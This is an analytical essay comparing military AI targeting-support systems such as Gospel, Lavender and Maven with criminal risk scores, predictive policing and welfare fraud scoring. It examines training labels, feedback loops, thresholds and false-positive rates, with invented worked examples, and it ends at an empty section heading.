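# AI targeting support compared with predictive policing, criminal risk scores and welfare fraud scoring

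## The systems being compared and the question they share

AI targeting support is software that helps armed forces choose whom and what to attack. It searches intelligence such as drone video, satellite images and phone records, and suggests people, buildings or vehicles as possible targets. Officers then decide whether to strike. Courts, police forces and welfare agencies use similar software to estimate which defendants will be arrested again, where burglaries will happen or which benefit claims are fraudulent, and an official decides how to respond. All of these are decision-support systems, which recommend or rank options and leave the formal decision to a person.

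The institutions that use these systems defend them in similar terms. The IDF (2024), Israel's military, states in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* that its tools help analysts sort information, that an analyst always identifies the target and that a commander approves the strike. *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026), a survey by the research organisation RAND, notes that American justice agencies generally present risk scores as advisory, with people keeping formal authority. It still classes the tools as high-risk because the scores often shape what happens to people. The systems share the question of whether the person really makes the decision. Researchers, auditors and judges have had years to examine that question in civilian life but very little chance to examine it in war.

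Most of the systems follow the same sequence. Software turns records into a risk score, a number or grade estimating how likely a person or place is to have a given property or outcome. The agency picks a threshold and flags cases that score above it for action. A person then checks the recommendation before it takes effect, a step called human review. A person or place wrongly flagged is a false positive, and one wrongly missed is a false negative.

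### Courts, police and welfare offices

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial product that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. *Predicting Enemies* (2018), an early article by the law professor Ashley Deeks comparing civilian and military prediction tools, lists the inputs to COMPAS: past offences, drug use, gang ties, family history, housing, schooling, work, and arrests among the person's friends. Judges in several American states see the scores at sentencing. In *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a judge passed a long sentence partly because COMPAS had rated the defendant high risk, and the defendant could not inspect the algorithm.

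Judges use the Public Safety Assessment, which the Laura and John Arnold Foundation developed, earlier, when they decide whether an arrested person goes home or waits for trial in jail. It uses nine facts about age, the current charge and criminal history, and needs no interview. It produces one score for the risk of missing a court date, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a flag for possible violence. A high score or a flag can lead to jail before trial or release on stricter conditions.

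Predictive policing comes in two forms. Place-based systems forecast where and when crime is likely. One of them, HunchLab, combined past crime rates with weather, season, sporting events and socioeconomic data, and updated its forecast for every police shift. Commanders send patrols to the flagged blocks, so residents meet more officers and may face more stops. Person-based systems rank individuals. Chicago's Strategic Subject List ranked about 1,400 people by their chance of involvement in a shooting, as gunman or victim, using past offences, reported gang membership and the records of people arrested alongside them. Being listed drew police attention to people who might have committed no offence. Warren and colleagues attribute the programme's end to an evaluation that did not find people on the list more likely to commit or suffer gun violence.

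Welfare fraud scoring ranks benefit recipients by how likely they are to have claimed money wrongly. The Dutch city of Rotterdam used such a machine-learning model from 2017 to 2021 and investigated people near the top of its list. A caseworker or fraud investigator looks at the flagged file, asks for documents or visits the home, and may stop payments or demand money back.

### Targeting support

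The IDF says Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, combines large amounts of data and suggests that an analyst investigate particular physical objects that may be linked to an armed group. The army first used it in operations in 2021. Army rules require the analyst to examine the basis for the suggestion independently, and an authorised intelligence officer to approve the result. A building that passes both steps may go to a commander as a proposed target.

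Lavender deals with people, and much about it is disputed. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 and Local Call reported that the system scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 and marked as many as 37,000 of them as suspected militants (summarised in Fortune, 2024). One source said the human reviewers were a "rubber stamp" who spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to check that the person was male (reproduced in Longreads, 2024). A post from the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy gives the reported error rate as ten per cent.

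The IDF told the *Guardian* that it uses no AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist, and that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups. UPI (2024) found the distinction hard to follow because Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, so a database of supposed members amounts to a list of potential targets. Both sides accept that Lavender brings together data on individuals and that a person approves each target, but they disagree about whether it rates people and how much work the approver does first.

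The American counterpart grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in April 2017 to search its drone video with computer vision. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) puts that footage at more than four million hours by 2019, far more than analysts could watch. Within its first year Maven was supporting operations against the Islamic State. The Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir, combines such detections with other intelligence on one screen, where staff can follow possible targets and plan strikes. A May 2024 contract opened it to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By March 2026 the Pentagon planned to make it a permanent programme with long-term funding, according to a memo described in iGuRu.gr's *Maven Smart System στο οπλοστάσιο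 των ΗΠΑ* (2026).

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. Diplomats have argued about such weapons for years but have only recently turned to decision support. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, compare the two by dividing targeting into four phases: setting goals, drawing up target lists, carrying out the attack and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate only in the third phase, while decision support can be used in any of them. People who launch an autonomous weapon choose a type of target in advance, and the weapon matches particular objects to that type, whereas an officer using a decision-support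 system decides about a particular person or building.

An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. The number of wrongful strikes a system causes through misidentification is the number of its false positives multiplied by the share that lead to an attack. That share is close to 1 for an unsupervised autonomous weapon. For decision support it could be anything from 0 to 1, depending on how much time, information and freedom to refuse the reviewers have.

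This is why critics doubt that the difference settles the ethical questions. Blanchard and Bruun warn that the officer can become a passive approver, partly through automation bias, which means following a machine's advice when it is wrong, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. Nadibaidze and colleagues object to the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens human judgement, when it may weaken it. They add that officers often work with several connected systems at once, so one tool's output can influence a decision made much later with another. The same equipment can also fall on either side of the boundary. Crews can run the American Patriot air-defence missile in a manual mode, in which an operator engages the target, or in an automatic mode, in which the system does.

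Human review still has some value because a reviewer with time and good information can stop a bad strike, which nobody can do once an unsupervised weapon is on its way. But the presence of a reviewer does not show how often this happens.

### Deeks's forecast

Deeks wrote before the public knew of most of these military systems. She set autonomous weapons aside and concentrated on algorithms that make recommendations to American officers. She predicted that militaries holding prisoners would borrow from bail and parole tools, because they face the similar problem of judging whether a prisoner will return to the fight if released. The United States had many such decisions to make, having detained at least 150,000 people in Afghanistan and Iraq. She also predicted that militaries choosing where to patrol and whom to attack would borrow from predictive policing, because an army fighting groups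 without uniforms or a written doctrine has to infer from behaviour who the enemy is. She imagined homes and people coded green, yellow or red, as they already were in a police product called Beware.

She said she had found no evidence that the Pentagon was studying police software, but she cited precedents. In 2006 the military used an algorithm to predict where insurgents in Iraq were placing bombs. Project Maven had just begun when she wrote, and the National Security Agency had searched phone contacts for people close to al-Qaeda. That programme, Skynet, looks much like a civilian risk score. Nadibaidze and colleagues write that the software scored people in Pakistan by their calls and travel, and that high scores marked suspected couriers.

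Her list of shared problems began with data quality. Researchers had built one bail algorithm from the records of more than 500,000 New York defendants and could check who was arrested again. An army entering a foreign country has no comparable data. In Iraq, the military got less information from bombs that exploded than from bombs that failed, so it knew most about the least effective ones. The next problem was bias. Arrest records reflect police habits, and in war a programmer might treat owning a gun as a sign of danger in Afghanistan or Yemen, where it is common. Opacity would also be worse in war, because a defendant at least knows that a score exists, while a person flagged by a military algorithm may never find out. Oversight would be weaker too, because American courts had already declined to look closely at sentencing algorithms and have few opportunities to review a strike abroad.

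Deeks expected soldiers to be at least as prone to automation bias as judges, since workload, complex tasks and time pressure all make it worse. Her evidence for that was a literature review in a medical informatics journal. She also suggested that soldiers would trust software more because they know technology better than judges do, but this is a guess.

She called the combination a "double black box", an opaque algorithm inside a secretive military operation. She proposed "strategic transparency", in which the military would explain publicly why it uses such tools, on what legal basis, how it tests its data and how it trains users to resist automation bias, while keeping particular operations secret. Under her proposal, officers would treat a prediction as one piece of intelligence among others, and doctrine would allow them to discount any prediction whose basis they could not explain.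 She conceded that outsiders could read the standards but might have no way to check whether the military had met them.

Much of the prediction about targeting has come true, though the best-known case is Israel's. Gospel reportedly focuses on places and Lavender on people, a division also found in predictive policing. Suppliers overlap too, since Palantir built a person-based policing tool for New Orleans and makes the military's Maven Smart System. This does not prove that any method passed between policing and the military, and Deeks had acknowledged that military tools might have a separate origin. The public record on detention is much thinner.

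The IDF has been only partly open. Its account, published in June 2024 after the press reports and last updated in October 2026, sets out procedures but gives no error rates or test results. Deeks had also thought that reliable algorithms might make operations more precise. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm. Civilian harm rose when the military introduced the software. The timing alone cannot show that the software was to blame, but it does not support the claim of greater precision.

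### Whether civilian lessons apply in war

Those who think the civilian lessons apply to AI targeting support point to similar working conditions. Busy officials must accept or reject each entry on a list produced by software they cannot fully inspect, using records shaped partly by earlier official decisions. If judges and caseworkers rely on the list in those conditions, intelligence analysts with less time and less outside scrutiny will probably do so too. Deeks makes broadly this argument.

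Others hold that war is too different for the comparison to be useful. Police try to deter crime, whereas soldiers may lawfully kill enemy fighters. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires soldiers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to verify targets, but it permits some civilian deaths if they are not excessive relative to the military gain. Defenders of the Israeli tools add that targeting involves more people than a bail hearing does. Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, academics quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), call the software only "a very preliminary" part of the process. On that view, an experiment with one judge and one score is weak evidence about decisions made by a chain of analysts, intelligence officers and commanders.

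Deeks herself made a point that supports this side in a 2019 post for the International Committee of the Red Cross. She took up the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian's idea of a "portability trap", the harm that can follow when people move an algorithm from the social setting it was built for to another. A conviction follows a contest over evidence, and even an arrest requires probable cause, but a military's records of who was a "threat" are less likely to have been tested in this way.

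However, her example makes the military case harder. If wartime records are worse than court records, an army cannot answer criticism of COMPAS by pointing out that war is different. A longer chain of review helps only if later reviewers look at the evidence again rather than rely on the first approval. The comparison has to go step by step, because a finding about how people treat advice when hurried may hold for both analysts and judges, while a finding about rearrest records may have no military equivalent. The four domains differ most in their consequences.

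| Domain | What the system predicts | Who reviews | What can happen to the person | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal risk scores | Missed court dates, new arrests, reoffending | Judge, parole board or corrections officer | Jail before trial, a longer sentence, stricter supervision | In part: a court can order release but cannot return the time |
| Predictive policing | Where crime will occur, or who will shoot or be shot | Police commanders and patrol officers | More patrols, stops and surveillance, sometimes arrest | In part: police can remove a flag, but an arrest record may remain |
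| Welfare fraud scoring | Which claims are wrong or fraudulent | Caseworker or fraud investigator | Investigation, stopped payments, a demand for repayment | Often: the agency can repay money, though not every loss that followed |
| Targeting support | Who belongs to an armed group, or which objects have a military use | Intelligence analyst, approving officer and commander | Surveillance or attack, with death or injury also for people nearby | Only before the strike |

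## What the systems predict, and the records they learn from

Developers build a risk score by fitting software to past cases. Each case needs a label, the recorded outcome that the software learns to predict. The label is rarely exactly what users care about, because many crimes and frauds go unrecorded and armed groups do not publish lists of their members.

A judge deciding on bail wants to know whether the defendant will commit a crime if released. Criminal risk scores predict the narrower outcomes of rearrest, a missed court date or a new conviction, according to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on these tools. Courts can record missed dates reliably because they see who turns up, but arrest records are a less reliable measure of crime. At a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025),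 the computer scientist Elissa Redmiles pointed out that arrest data can include wrongful arrests and omit every crime for which police arrested nobody.

Place-based policing software predicts recorded crime, which depends on residents calling the police and on officers noticing offences. Welfare fraud models predict whether investigators would find fraud, based on their conclusions in past cases. A system like Lavender, as journalists describe it, estimates how closely a person resembles people intelligence officers already consider members of an armed group.

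A stand-in can still give a useful score. Leaving false records aside, the rate that a model learns for any group of similar people is:

recorded rate = true rate × chance that a true case enters the record

If police catch a quarter of offenders everywhere, the scores come out too low but still rank people in the right order. If the chance of being recorded varies, the ranking can be wrong too. Suppose 20 per cent of people in each of two neighbourhoods will offend, and police catch half of the offenders in one and a quarter in the other. The recorded rates are 10 and 5 per cent, so the model rates people in the more heavily policed neighbourhood as twice the risk, and more data of the same kind will not correct this. The dispute over COMPAS's error rates for black and white defendants also relies on arrest records.

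### Outcomes that nobody observes

Sometimes an official's decision determines whether there is any outcome to record. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

In a hypothetical example, a judge meets 100 defendants with the same age, charge and criminal history, jails the 40 who seem most dangerous and releases the rest. Police later rearrest 6 of the 60 released, so a developer who fits a model to those 60 gets a risk of 10 per cent. The records don't show what the 40 in jail would have done, so the developer can't tell from them whether 10 per cent is right for the whole group. If the judge reacted only to the defendants' manner, perhaps 4 of the 40 would have been rearrested, and the estimate is right. But the judge may have noticed a real sign of danger, such as a threat made in court. In that case perhaps 16 of the 40 would have been rearrested, and the true risk for the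 whole group is 22 per cent.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish between facts available to the tool, facts available only to the judge, and irrelevant influences such as fatigue. They find that studies testing these tools often pay too little attention to how the outcomes came to be observed. Where courts assign cases more or less at random, researchers can partly address this problem by using the outcomes of defendants released by lenient judges to estimate what would have happened to similar people jailed by strict ones. This method can't provide estimates for defendants whom every judge would jail.

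Rotterdam's welfare model had a similar problem. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports and WIRED, who obtained the model in 2023, found that the city had trained it on 12,707 past investigations. The city knew the outcome only for people its officials had chosen to investigate. The label also mixed honest mistakes with deliberate fraud.

In a hypothetical example, one welfare recipient in ten has claimed wrongly in each of two districts. Investigators check 100 people at random in the first district and find 10 wrongful claims. In the second, they open a file only after a tip from a neighbour, and they find 30 wrongful claims in 100 files. A model fitted to those 200 files rates the second district as three times as risky, although the true rate is the same in both. Counting everyone who was not investigated as honest would not solve this, because a district would then look worse simply for having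 had more checks. Investigating a random sample in both districts would solve it, but would intrude on people whom nobody suspects.

The action that follows a high score determines which mistakes stay hidden. A welfare office investigates the people it flags, so it can discover its false positives, but it never learns of fraud among people with low scores. In bail decisions the false positives stay hidden, because a court that jails a high-scoring defendant cannot learn whether that person would have stayed out of trouble. A low-scoring defendant who offends after release may well appear in the arrest records.

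### Patrols that produce their own data

In predictive policing, the decisions can also alter the data for the next prediction. PredPol, a widely used place-based product, takes the type, place and time of past crimes and feeds them into an algorithm adapted from earthquake research, as Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias* explains. Seismologists expect aftershocks near a recent earthquake, and PredPol's designers expected further burglaries near a recent burglary. In its published form, the algorithm gives each square on the map a predicted crime rate for day *t*:

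λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's usual rate. Each earlier crime, on day tᵢ, adds a boost to that rate. The boost's total size depends on θ, and ω is the speed at which it fades. If the boost halves every week, a burglary today counts eight times as much as one three weeks ago. Police then patrol the squares with the highest rates. If they record more crime there because they are present, those squares get a further boost.

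The statistician Kristian Lum and her colleague William Isaac tested this idea in 2016 by running PredPol's published algorithm on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California, in 2010. Lum summarised the work in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), a post for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. Survey data suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city but, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016), parts of West Oakland and the area around International Boulevard had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other places. The algorithm sent its simulated patrols mostly to these neighbourhoods, where many residents were black or Latino. When Lum and Isaac then added 20 per cent to the crimes recorded wherever the patrols went, the gap between the predictions for targeted and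 untargeted places widened.

This was a simulation, and Oakland's police were not following the forecasts. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that later studied PredPol's real output, notes that Lum and Isaac had no actual predictions to examine. Another objection was that PredPol uses crime reports, not arrests. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were a version of the department's crime reports. That answers the objection only in part. Drug offences rarely have a victim who calls the police, so they mostly enter the records when an officer finds them, whereas burglary victims usually report the crime wherever the patrols are. The simulation is therefore good evidence about offences that police discover but weak evidence about burglary.

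*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Danielle Ensign and colleagues, 2017) models the feedback loop mathematically, using an urn that holds balls of two colours, one for each neighbourhood. Each day someone draws a ball and puts it back, and the police patrol the neighbourhood of that colour. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour, which makes them more likely to patrol there again.

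The table shows the average course of such a process, using invented figures rounded at each step. Neighbourhood A has twice as much crime as B, so a patrol finds a crime on 60 per cent of visits to A and 30 per cent of visits to B. Each neighbourhood starts with 10 recorded crimes. In each round, the police divide 100 patrols between the two according to their total recorded crimes so far.

| Round | Patrols to A / B | Crimes found in A / B | Total records for A / B | A's share of the next patrols |
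|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 / 50 | 30 / 15 | 40 / 25 | 62% |
| 2 | 62 / 38 | 37 / 11 | 77 / 36 | 68% |
| 3 | 68 / 32 | 41 / 10 | 118 / 46 | 72% |
| 4 | 72 / 28 | 43 / 8 | 161 / 54 | 75% |

Neighbourhood A has two-thirds of the crime, so a proportional split would give it 67 per cent of the patrols. Its share passes that figure after two rounds and keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues proved that in the long run practically every patrol goes to the neighbourhood with more crime, however small the difference. If the two have equal crime, the urn does not correct an unequal start. A neighbourhood that begins with 60 per cent of the records will, on average, keep 60 per cent, though luck in the early draws can permanently raise or lower its share.

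The proposed remedy is to give a discovered crime less weight the more likely the police were to be there. In the second round above, dividing crimes by patrols gives rates of 0.60 (37 from 62) and 0.29 (11 from 38), which are close to the true rates. Reports from residents slow the runaway process because they arrive whether or not a patrol is nearby, but in the model they do not stop it.

### How far the evidence from policing supports the loop

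Later evidence shows skewed predictions more clearly than it shows a feedback loop. Rashida Richardson, a law professor, told the National Academies workshop about The Markup's analysis, which found that the neighbourhoods with the fewest white residents received the most predictions. A feedback loop would produce that pattern, but so would one old set of biased records or a real difference in reported crime. Telling these explanations apart would require following patrols and records through several rounds of prediction.

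Amnesty International UK argued in February 2025 that such a loop exists in Britain. Computer Weekly's *UK police forces ‘supercharging racism’ with predictive policing* reports that Amnesty counted at least 33 police forces that had used predictive tools, 32 of them to predict where crime would happen and 11 to assess people. Amnesty reasoned that biased stop-and-search records lead to more searches of the same communities, which then produce more such records. It called repetition of the old discrimination "highly likely", but it inferred this from how the systems work and did not measure how records changed over time. The police chiefs' council replied that forces concentrate on the areas with the most reported crime, as the public would expect. This is a reasonable defence for burglary but a very weak one for stop-and-search.

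Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler's *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* analysed the best experiment on this question, a Los Angeles trial in which patrols followed the algorithm's map on some days and a human analyst's map on others, chosen at random. The ethnic mix of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two. Two of the three researchers had helped to found PredPol, but the random assignment makes this less of a worry. A bigger limitation is that the analysts worked from the same department's records as the algorithm, so both maps could have shared an older bias. The trial tested only whether the software made arrests more biased than existing practice.

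Charlotte Gill, a criminologist at the same workshop, explained that people report more crime when they come to trust the police. A successful programme can therefore show up in the records as a rise in crime, and a model that treats reports as a count of crimes would send more patrols. Where people distrust the police, their problems may never be recorded.

Chicago's Strategic Subject List shows how a score assigned to a person can affect the outcome it predicts. Oakland North describes Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no record of violence, who learned he was on the list when an officer came to his home to warn him against committing crimes. McDaniel was later shot. Redmiles cited the case as a possible self-fulfilling prophecy, though a single case cannot establish that it was one.

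Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood provided better evidence in their 2016 evaluation for RAND. They compared the 426 people on an early version of the list with similar people who were not on it, and found that those listed were more likely to be arrested for a shooting, though no more likely to be shot. They suggested that some officers had used the list to find suspects for unsolved cases. If so, the extra arrests do not show that people on the list were more likely to shoot someone, and a developer who used those arrests as labels for the next version would be training it partly on the effects of the previous one.

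### What Lavender reportedly learned from

Human Rights Watch (2024) gives the fullest technical account of Lavender, but it infers the method from a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, about a tool "for finding new terrorists". The organisation believes this was Lavender or something built on the same technology, and identifies the method as positive unlabelled learning. The Lieber Institute's legal analysis, *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, calls it supervised learning instead. The IDF denies using AI to predict who is a terrorist.

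Positive unlabelled learning starts from a list of known members. Everyone else is unlabelled, including both civilians and unidentified members. The software estimates how likely a person with given traits is to be on the list. Charles Elkan and Keith Noto showed in 2008 that, if the list is a random sample of the members, this estimate equals the chance of membership multiplied by the share of members already known. Dividing the estimate by that share therefore gives the chance of membership. If intelligence has identified a quarter of the members and the software returns 0.2, the chance of membership is 0.8. The same equation applies to recorded crime, and it fails here for the same reason when some members are more likely to be recorded than others.

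Israel's list was probably not a random sample. In +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a senior officer said the army did not know who the junior operatives were because it had not routinely tracked them before the war. Yet most of the people the Lavender system reportedly marked were supposed to be junior. A model trained largely on commanders and other closely watched men might flag people who resemble or telephone them, and those people are not necessarily ordinary fighters. The number of people of each rank in the training data is not public.

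Some labels may have been wrong. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the team used "Hamas operative" loosely. The source said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. This worried the source because civil defence workers communicate like civilians. If the software learns their habits as signs of membership, it will flag other civilians who share them.

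Lavender's reported ten per cent error rate comes from the same sources, who said that officers had checked several hundred of its selections by hand. The rate depends on how the checkers defined an operative. If they used as loose a definition as the trainers had, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct selection.

The best-known examples of Lavender's possible inputs come from a 2021 book about a similar "target machine" by Yossi Sariel, then commander of Unit 8200. They include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. Sariel wrote that people choose such features at first and the machine later finds its own. It is not certain that Lavender uses these features, and The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) notes that its sources did not specify Lavender's training data.

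If Lavender does use signals such as frequent phone changes, the war changed what they mean. A man who often switched phones before October 2023 may have been hiding from surveillance. Afterwards, hundreds of thousands of people fled their homes, lost phones or lent them to relatives. One of +972 Magazine's sources said that Palestinians "change phones all the time" in war. The reported mistakes are consistent with this. Lavender flagged relatives of militants, people who shared an operative's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to an operative. Deeks gives an older example of a system used in conditions it was not built for. The American military had a missile-defence program designed for the upper atmosphere, where it was reasonable to treat every object as hostile. It reused the program at lower altitudes, where that assumption was wrong, and the program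 shot down two friendly aircraft.

Deeks expected armies to have too little data about foreign populations, though she noted that Israel was likely to have detailed files on almost everyone it captured. In Gaza, the reported surveillance covered most of the 2.3 million residents. Israel had far more information about people's behaviour than verified information about who was a fighter. This imbalance was extreme in the American Skynet programme. According to leaked slides, the National Security Agency trained the system on six known couriers and tested whether it could find a seventh among 100,000 other phone users in Pakistan. The Intercept reported in 2015 that Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, had one of the highest scores. A reporter who travels to interview militants has movements and phone contacts much like a courier's.

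Armies also use proxies to count civilians. Human Rights Watch describes an Israeli tool that divided Gaza into 620 blocks and tracked more than a million mobile phones to estimate how much of each block's population had left. Such a count misses people whose phones have flat batteries, and Israel had cut Gaza's power lines. Data apparently from the same system, which the army seems to have published by mistake, contained population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census. Even a simple record can go out of date, as did the one behind the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

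### Whether targeting has a feedback loop

A feedback loop in targeting would need three steps: the score changes what the army does, the army's actions create new records, and a later version of the score uses those records. +972 Magazine's sources gave testimony for the first step, saying that officers copied names from Lavender's lists into tracking systems such as Where's Daddy, which alerted them when a tracked man entered his family home. One source reported adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system in a day because the number of attacks had fallen.

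Tracking must create some new records, since it logs where a person goes and may show whom he meets. If contact with a suspect raises a person's score, a mistaken flag could spread suspicion to others. The army would watch the flagged man more closely and learn more about his brothers and colleagues, and their scores would rise because of their link to him. Chicago's list also used arrest ties between people, so this problem is not limited to war. But no public account shows that data from Where's Daddy flowed back into Lavender, and the spread of suspicion through contacts is an inference from the features in Sariel's book.

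Records of strikes could supply false labels more directly. In 2012 the New York Times reported that the Obama administration counted all men of military age killed in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later proved them innocent. In 2015 The Intercept published documents in which the American military classed unidentified people killed in strikes as enemies. If developers treated such entries as confirmed fighters, a civilian killed by mistake would become a training example of a fighter, and people with similar habits would score higher. The counting practice is documented for American strikes, but nobody has shown that either country trained a targeting model on records of people it killed.

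It is unclear whether Lavender had a feedback loop like the one in predictive policing. The Guardian reports that Unit 8200 refined the algorithm in the first weeks of the war, but does not say what data it used. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, found no indication of a process for correcting the model while it was in use. Sylvia (2025) lists a lack of assessments after operations among the concerns about the Israeli systems. If RUSI and Sylvia are right, there may have been no such loop, because no results were fed back into the model. In that case, Lavender would have kept repeating its original mistakes.

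False positives are hard to detect in both targeting and bail decisions. A jailed defendant cannot show that he would have obeyed the law if released, and a man killed in a strike cannot show that he was a civilian. An army that does not investigate its strikes will therefore seldom discover these errors. It is more likely to learn about the fighters it missed, because some of them attack.

### Present status, and an enemy who adapts

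Bail tools and most predictive policing systems forecast future conduct. Targeting support often classifies a person's current status, such as whether a man belongs to Hamas's military wing. In this respect, the most similar civilian system is welfare fraud scoring, which also concerns an existing fact. This should make targeting easier, because good intelligence might establish whether the man is a member, while nobody can yet check whether a burglary will happen next month.

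The military label is harder to confirm in practice. A court that releases a defendant learns within months whether police have arrested the person again, and a welfare investigator can ask for bank statements. Membership of an armed group does not become apparent with time, and suspects have good reason to hide it. It is also unclear who belongs in the category. One of +972's sources asked whether a person counts as an operative if he helps Hamas without a salary, or used to belong and has left. Deeks notes that under international humanitarian law, civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. A person's legal status can therefore change in a day, while a score built from months of phone records changes slowly.

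The other difference is that an enemy tries to defeat the model. An armed group can ban phones, pass messages by hand or swap devices among its members. Deeks concluded that a useful military algorithm would have to predict repeatedly how the enemy will respond to being predicted. Some civilians also try to defeat the models used on them. A burglar can avoid a patrolled street, and a fraudster can learn which claims attract attention, but a defendant cannot change his age or past convictions, which count heavily in bail scores.

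Such evasion lets fighters escape and also raises the share of civilians among the people flagged. Suppose 100 fighters and 100 civilians in an area have the calling pattern that a model treats as suspicious, so that half of the people it flags are fighters. The group notices, and 80 of the fighters stop using phones. The model now flags 120 people, 100 of them civilians, although neither the software nor the civilians' behavior has changed. To retrain the model, an army would need new, reliable examples of fighters under the changed conditions, and those examples would now be harder to find.

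## How a score becomes a list: thresholds, base rates and false positives

A score has no effect until an official decides how high it must be to trigger action. Lowering the threshold catches more offenders, fraudsters or fighters but also flags more people who are none of these. Better software makes the trade-off less severe, but someone still has to decide how many wrongful detentions to accept to prevent one crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore call the choice normative rather than empirical. They ask, for example, whether a 20 per cent risk of reoffending should count as high, and whether violent crimes call for a lower threshold than others.

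A rule from decision theory connects the threshold to the costs of the two mistakes. Let p be the probability that a person has the property the system looks for. C_FP is the cost of flagging someone who lacks it, and C_FN is the cost of missing someone who has it. Flagging the person has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and leaving the person alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is the less costly choice when:

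p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the official should act when p is above 0.5. If a welfare office considers a needless request for bank statements, say, a tenth as bad as a missed fraud, it should ask for them when p is above 1/11, or about 0.09. If a wrongful killing is, say, ten times as bad as a missed fighter, an army should strike only when p is above 10/11, or about 0.91. Two officers who agree on all the evidence about a man may still disagree about that ratio. International humanitarian law has its own rule for cases of doubt, but it does not specify a number.

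The rule assumes that a correct flag does no harm, which is roughly true of a letter asking for documents but not of bombing a house. Sources told +972 Magazine that in the first weeks of the war in Gaza, officers were allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians to kill one junior operative. If each civilian death counted ten times as much as a missed fighter, no such strike would be acceptable, even if the target were certain to be a fighter. An allowance of 15 can be justified by this kind of weighing only if killing a junior fighter counts at least as much as 15 civilian deaths. The IDF replied that it weighs the military advantage and the expected civilian harm individually for each target.

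The rule also needs a real probability, and a score of 80 out of 100 should not be read as an 80 per cent chance unless someone has checked that it is one. Researchers call a tool calibrated if, for example, about 10 per cent of the people it gives a 10 per cent risk go on to reoffend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few studies of court tools report calibration. No public evidence shows that nine in ten of the people Lavender rated 90 were militants.

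### From a threshold to a list of names

Most people in any population are not fighters or fraudsters, so a small error rate among them can still put many wrong names on a list. The precision of the list depends on the share of true cases that the system catches (s), the base rate (b) and the false positive rate (f):

precision = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

The top of the fraction is the share of the whole population that the system flags correctly, and the bottom is that share plus the share it flags wrongly.

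The table applies the formula to an invented area with 550,000 adults, including 30,000 fighters in the first two rows and 5,500 in the last. The figures do not describe any real system.

| Threshold | Base rate | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (s = 90%, f = 0.58%) | 5.5% | 27,000 | about 3,000 | 90% |
| Loose (s = 95%, f = 2%) | 5.5% | 28,500 | 10,400 | 73% |
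| Strict, with fewer fighters present | 1% | 4,950 | about 3,200 | 61% |

Loosening the threshold adds 1,500 fighters and about 7,400 civilians to the list. Only 17 per cent of the added people are fighters, but an officer who checks only the precision of the whole longer list will see 73 per cent. An army deciding whether to loosen its threshold should use the 17 per cent figure, because the added people are the ones the decision affects. By the cost rule, adding them is justified only if missing a fighter is at least about five times as bad as wrongly flagging a civilian.

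The strict list has a similar problem. Its average precision is 90 per cent, just short of the 91 per cent that the rule required, but the people who barely passed the threshold are less likely to be fighters than those at the top. One of +972 Magazine's sources defended acting on uncertain names by saying that "statistically it's fine". That reasoning applies the list's average to each person on it, including those with the weakest evidence against them.

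In the last row, the software and threshold are unchanged, and the system is no more likely to flag any given civilian. Precision falls to 61 per cent only because there are fewer fighters to find. This could happen if an army tested a system in one district and then used it in a quieter one. It could also happen in the same district over time, because killing or capturing the fighters on the list lowers the base rate among everyone who remains. Precision falls further when targets are very rare. If a system with a false positive rate of 0.58 per cent searched 100,000 phone users for a single courier, as the American Skynet test did, it would produce about 580 wrong names.

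### The measured accuracy of court tools

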